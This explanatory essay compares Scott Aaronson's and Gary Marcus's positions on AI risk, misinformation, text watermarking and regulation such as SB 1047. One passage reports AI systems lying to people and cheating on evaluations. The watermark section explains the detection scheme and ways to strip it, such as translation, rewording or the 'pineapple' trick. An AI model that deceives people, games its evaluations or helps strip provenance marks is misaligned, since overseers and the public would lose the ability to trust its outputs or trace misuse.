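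Marcus also gave an argument that does not depend on AI being stupid. He would bet a lot that LLMs were approaching diminishing returns, but he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that if there was even a 5% chance he was wrong, governments should start preparing at once, since a global treaty tends to take a decade. This position is also consistent, just as someone can expect their house not to burn down and still buy insurance. But the danger in this argument comes from AI that turns out more capable than Marcus expects, and Aaronson always found that kind of worry coherent.

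### Does a smarter model do less harm?

Aaronson denied that his fourth question implied that smarter models are safer, as some readers had thought. In the comments, he wrote that a smarter model might be better at both following safety instructions and deceiving people. He claimed only that anyone who thinks LLMs are dangerous because they are stupid should expect them to get safer as they get smarter, "all else being equal".

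All else is unlikely to stay equal, because people use a better product more and check it less. In a hypothetical example, an older model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and users act on 10% of its answers without checking them. If they are no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, they act on errors in 2% of all answers. The next model gets only 5% wrong, but users trust it enough to act on 60% of its answers unchecked, so these harmful errors rise to 3% of all answers. The rate would have stayed at 2% if users had acted on 40% of the new model's answers unchecked. Total harm grows further if people also ask more questions.

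A person can therefore consistently fear a model's mistakes and also fear a successor that makes fewer of them. The example is not evidence that reliance really grows that fast. But professionals may rely even on a poor tool, as in a case that a commenter quoted from the blog AI Snake Oil. The technology site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

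The CNET case also counts against another of Aaronson's arguments. In *Quips are what I've got*, a separate post replying to a commenter who kept insisting that GPT was a hoax, Aaronson argued that if LLMs are mere parrots and scaling will not improve them, there is no reason to pause. They could hardly form plans to take over the world, and everyone would soon notice that they were useless. But CNET noticed the errors only after it had published the articles, and a fraudster does not need the model to be truthful.

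The invented example is a weak argument for a pause, however. Correct answers that people act on without checking rise from 8% to 57% of all answers, and from four to 19 for every harmful error. Whether this gain outweighs the increase in harmful errors depends on how serious an error is. A bad film recommendation does very little harm, but a wrong drug dose could kill someone. Rules on use would also prevent more harm than a halt. If a rule kept unchecked reliance at 10%, harmful errors would fall to 0.5% of answers with the newer model, compared with 2% if development stopped at the older one.

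Marcus would have preferred such rules. About a month before the letter, he and the Canadian MP Michelle Rempel Garner had proposed a temporary ban on wide deployment but not on research. The ban would last until regulators could require evidence of safety and a gradual release, as they do for medicines. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested something similar in the comments on Aaronson's post. He argued that current models might already be doing harm, that restrictions on deployment are easier to verify, and that a company has less reason to train a model it cannot sell. Aaronson's fourth question is therefore a better objection to the letter Marcus signed than to the policy he wanted.

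### How Aaronson's view of the risk changed

Aaronson did not dismiss the case for slowing AI development. He wrote in March 2023 that treating AI with extreme caution struck him as "far from absurd", and that advanced AI might eventually need the same kind of safeguards as nuclear weapons. But he saw too many gaps in the story leading from the training of GPT-5 to the death of his children. Marcus likewise told an interviewer that June that he was not very concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough (Taipei Times, 2023). Both worried first about people misusing AI. Aaronson expected people using AI to kill others to become a danger well before any AI that forms such intentions itself.

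Aaronson also said that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative AI model might make him support a pause. The same week, commenters told him about a Belgian man who had killed himself after talking for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on a different model from ChatGPT. The man's widow said that he would still be alive without the chatbot. Aaronson answered one of these commenters on another point but did not discuss the death. Another reader objected that people have also killed themselves after reading books or watching films, and that nobody can count the suicides a chatbot has prevented.

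In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. Both lawsuits allege that a chatbot contributed to the death. It is unclear whether these cases meet Aaronson's condition, because the allegations do not establish a cause and he never said whether a single death would be "major" enough.

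The standard Aaronson suggested in February 2023 is easier to apply. He asked whether wonder should outweigh fear until the harm from chatbots reached 0.001% of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Cars kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, and 0.001% of that is 0.4, so one death a year that a chatbot actually caused would pass the threshold. Aaronson could then no longer dismiss the harm as negligible, though it would not follow that the technology should be stopped.

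When Aaronson did change his mind, he gave other reasons. In late May 2025 he wrote a post titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about a draft of the book of the same name, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. He noted that AI systems had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on the tests meant to evaluate them, and that AI companies were racing each other and dropping their earlier safety commitments. He was now "fully convinced" that governments had to become more cautious and that citizens should press them to do so, and he wished he had reached this position earlier.

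He remained less sure of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. He doubted that an AI's goals would be as independent of its abilities as they assume, and he suspected that practical obstacles would slow an AI that tried to cover the earth with self-replicating machines within days. He asked for more regulation and safety research but did not call for a halt to scaling.

Aaronson's new position was closer to Marcus's on policy, partly because of the conduct of the companies, which had alarmed Marcus in 2023. But Aaronson still did not accept the argument about mediocre AI. In 2025 he was frightened by how much the systems could do.

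## What did they agree on about misinformation and regulation?

Within a month of each other in late 2022, Aaronson and Marcus each warned that people could now use language models to produce propaganda, spam and fraud in bulk. Most of the evidence that they agreed comes from separate posts and interviews. The main exception is a podcast they recorded together in 2023. In 2024 they supported the same California bill, also in separate posts.

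### The falling price of propaganda

In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, Marcus argued in *AI's Jurassic Park moment* that language models often get facts wrong, are easy to automate, and cost almost nothing to run. Russian troll farms spent over a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election, he wrote, while anyone could buy a custom-trained model outright for less than $500,000. He also cited a RAND report on Russia's "firehose" propaganda, which relies on volume and confusion rather than a consistent story.

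When Marcus adapted the piece for Scientific American as *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, he added an example from the independent researcher Shawn Oakley. Oakley asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines "in the style of disinformation", and it cited a nonexistent medical study with invented statistics.

Marcus's cost comparison is a little misleading, because a troll farm pays for more than text. It also needs accounts that look real and readers who believe them.

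Aaronson had raised the same worry in November 2022, before ChatGPT, in a comment under his post *Reform AI Alignment*. He expected language models to get better at impersonation, propaganda and academic plagiarism. In 2023 he told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he fully expected states and companies to generate propaganda, spam and hoaxes. He said they could do so already, but GPT let them scale it up very cheaply. Aaronson had come to this argument about cost, which Marcus also made, partly through trolls on his blog who were impersonating people convincingly without help from AI.

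They proposed different remedies. Marcus wanted websites to ban misleading automated content and to check that accounts belong to real people. He thought governments might have to treat misinformation somewhat like libel if someone spread it maliciously and in large volumes. He also wanted researchers to connect language models to databases and reasoning programs to build new AI that could check claims. Aaronson wanted to make machine-written text recognisable. His method would not detect falsehoods, since it would flag an accurate press release written by GPT and miss a lie typed by a person.

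### What Marcus asked the Senate for

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make. Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*. His second proposal was a nimble agency to monitor what happened afterwards. He also called for a neutral global organisation modelled on the physics laboratory CERN but devoted to AI safety, as Fox News reported in *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*.

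Altman surprised Marcus by supporting the global agency. In *Two models of AI oversight*, Marcus recalled that Altman had told him of his support just before the hearing. Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate, and he did.

In written answers that June, Marcus proposed that a company planning a large release should have to make a case that its system was safe, and that outside experts could demand more data. Small releases for research would need little more than registration. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) also wanted companies to be liable if people used their tools to mass-produce harmful misinformation.

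In the same answers, Marcus called for "licensing and watermarking" of all deployed generative AI, so that investigators can trace harm to its source. He did not say what kind of watermark he meant or how to put one in text. Aaronson had been working on text watermarking since the previous summer.

### How Aaronson's watermark works

OpenAI could have kept a record of everything GPT wrote and searched it on request, but Aaronson feared that clever queries would reveal what other people had used GPT for. It could also have trained a classifier to recognise AI text, but existing classifiers had attributed parts of the Bible to a machine, and they were likely to get worse as models learned to write more like people. Aaronson told Filan that he decided instead to change how GPT picks words.

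GPT gives each possible next token i a probability p_i and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method makes a choice that only looks random:

1. A function with a secret key takes the previous four tokens and a candidate token i, and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. Without the key, nobody can see a pattern in these numbers.
2. The program calculates r_i^(1/p_i) for every candidate and picks the token with the highest result.
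3. To check a text later, someone with the key recalculates r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). A total that is too high reveals the watermark.

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the function returns 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Then 0.2^(1/0.7) is about 0.10 and 0.8^(1/0.3) is about 0.48, so the program picks the second token even though it was less likely.

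The second token still wins exactly 30% of the time, averaged over all possible values of r. For a given r_2, it wins whenever r_1 is below r_2^(7/3). Since r_1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability r_2^(7/3), which averages 1/(7/3 + 1) = 0.3 over all values of r_2. The watermark therefore does not make the writing worse, which surprised some people Aaronson told about it.

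In ordinary text the values of r are spread evenly, and the score averages 1 per token. When GPT is choosing between two equally likely tokens, the method picks the one with the larger r, which raises the average to 1.5. A hundred such choices give an expected total of 150, while a hundred tokens of ordinary text give 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The checker does not need the prompt, because r depends only on the text and the key.

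Real text contains fewer open choices. After "The ball rolls down the", GPT gives "hill" a probability of over 99%, which leaves almost no room for a watermark. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows in proportion to (1/δ²) log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how open the choice is, and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. Halving the entropy quadruples the text needed, but cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

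Light editing does not remove the watermark. Changing one token affects at most five values of r, so someone who replaces every twentieth token leaves about three-quarters of them intact. But a student can remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and running it through Google Translate, or by having a weaker model reword it. In slides for a May 2023 talk, also titled *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson described another trick, which is to ask GPT to put "pineapple" between every two words and then delete the pineapples. OpenAI could refuse such requests, but Aaronson had no defence against translation or rewording.

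The secret key causes a different problem. If OpenAI published it, anyone could check a text for the watermark, but anyone could also edit a text until it passed as unwatermarked, or forge the watermark to make OpenAI look responsible for something vile. If OpenAI kept it secret, everyone else would have to take OpenAI's word. Filan asked how the police could trust the company's answer about a letter that had helped terrorists. Aaronson wanted a scheme that let anyone check the watermark with a public key but required a private key to insert it, and he did not know how to build one. This matters for Marcus's purpose because a court should not have to rely on a company for the main evidence against it.

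### Why OpenAI did not release it

An OpenAI engineer, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, built a watermarking prototype that seemed to work well. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had argued over a text detector for about two years and had had it ready for about one. A person quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Willison noted in *4th August 2024* that the tool relied on watermarking. A survey OpenAI commissioned had found four-to-one support worldwide for AI detection.

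Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark. The method was "99.9% effective", according to internal documents, but OpenAI said people could easily defeat it by having another model reword the text.

Aaronson only partly foresaw the commercial difficulty of watermarking. He told Filan that if just three companies had the best models, "all we need to do is convince those three companies". But a company that adds a watermark alone may lose customers to the other two, and his own employer, OpenAI, did not use the system it developed. Voluntary promises did not solve the problem either. In summer 2023, OpenAI and Google promised the White House that they would develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system", according to the Columbia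 Journalism Review. OpenAI could argue that it kept this promise just by developing a system.

A legal requirement would remove the disadvantage of going first, which is a good argument for the mandatory watermarks Marcus prefers. OpenAI supported AB 3211, a 2024 California bill on labelling AI content, according to a Reuters report quoted in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. California's AI Transparency Act, also from 2024, requires hidden marks in images, audio and video but not in text.

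Google went further than OpenAI in October 2024 by publishing a method for watermarking text from models such as Gemini, as Axios reported in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). The method is part of SynthID, Google's family of watermarks. Neither Google's watermark nor any law will stop a government from writing propaganda with its own unmarked model. Aaronson expected many people to be running models as good as the best of 2023 or 2024 on their own computers by 2027, without safeguards. Watermarking is therefore more useful against students and casual spammers than against the states that both men worried about.

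### Public release, a pause and trust in the companies

Aaronson and Marcus discussed policy in summer 2023 on a podcast hosted by the writer Coleman Hughes. Yudkowsky, the third guest, wanted an international treaty to stop the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, enforced by destroying illegal data centres if necessary. In the transcript Aaronson published, *Will AI Destroy Us?*, he and Marcus both take AI safety seriously and reject bombing data centres for now.

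They disagreed about how much to prepare. Aaronson was not ready to support a global moratorium enforced by the threat of war, because he feared causing one catastrophe while trying to prevent another. Marcus, who had signed the pause letter that spring, placed himself "somewhat in between". He thought the danger Yudkowsky described had not arrived, but he wanted governments to start drafting treaties because commercial interests might be too strong by the time it arrived. A government could draft a treaty without pausing anything, so they were closer on this point than one would expect from the argument over the letter.

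They disagreed more substantially about public access. Marcus wanted a review before any large release. Aaronson wanted the public to see what AI could do, so that schools and governments had time to respond. He compared the problem to using an old shower that can go from freezing to scalding, where you have to turn the tap far enough to feel some heat and then slow down.

Marcus's staged releases would also provide feedback, but they would miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. A release to 100 million people would reveal it, but about a hundred of them would be seriously harmed. Trials are better suited to catching common faults, such as a chatbot readily giving dangerous medical advice. This favours Marcus's plan as a whole, which included both a review before release and monitoring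 afterwards.

They also trusted the companies to different degrees. In 2023 Aaronson told Filan that OpenAI was trying to strike "a really difficult balance" between critics who found it too open and those who found it too secretive. Marcus had lost confidence when Microsoft did not withdraw Sydney. By 2024 he was also accusing Altman of telling the Senate he favoured regulation while his team worked to weaken the EU's AI Act.

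### California's SB 1047

Soon after his leave ended, Aaronson publicly opposed OpenAI's position on SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to developers who spent more than $100 million training a model. They would have to give the government a safety plan, and could face lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable precautions and their AI caused a catastrophe. The bill also protected whistleblowers. It passed the State Assembly 48 to 16 and went to Governor Gavin Newsom.

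Aaronson supported the state AI bill in *In Support of SB 1047*. He thought it did "remarkably little" and that its opponents were running a scare campaign. He agreed in principle with OpenAI that AI regulation should be federal, but saw essentially no chance that Congress would act soon. Marcus also wanted a federal law and supported the state bill in the meantime.

Marcus saw the bill's mildness as a defeat. Late amendments had removed a proposed state agency and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he also complained that the bill mostly covered disasters costing over half a billion dollars and did little about misinformation. He still wanted Newsom to sign it, because companies that knew they could be sued might take more care. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open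 letter to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill, Marcus pointed out that the $100 million threshold spared small companies. Aaronson made the same argument.

In the comments on his post, Aaronson argued that anyone who thinks current AI is harmless should not object to liability, since it only matters if harm occurs. A commenter replied that companies would have to write safety plans even if nothing went wrong. The commenter added that companies would copy each other's plans, because doing what everyone else does is the best defence in court, and would then all fail in the same way. A plan costs little compared with a $100 million training run, but the copying is a more serious objection, and Aaronson's argument does not address it.

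Other commenters worried about open models, whose weights (the network's trained parameters) anyone can download and modify. The bill held the original developer responsible for many modified versions, and one commenter thought this would in effect forbid publishing the weights. Aaronson replied by imagining a company whose tests showed that its model could help anyone start a pandemic. He wrote that if liability stopped that company from publishing the weights, this was "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect".

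In 2023, Aaronson told Filan that restrictions would be justified once people could see AI harming someone. He later thought a company's own test results could be enough. This brought him closer to Marcus's proposal for review before release, although Aaronson was relying on the threat of a lawsuit and Marcus wanted an agency that could block a release.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that it ignored smaller models. Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, called this explanation disingenuous and wrote that society could not leave AI to the free market, just as it could not have left thermonuclear weapons to it. Marcus told KQED that the bill's value had been mainly symbolic. He thought Silicon Valley would conclude from the veto that it could "cause enormous chaos" and that probably nobody would make it clean up.

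A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out the liability for catastrophes that Aaronson and Marcus had both defended.
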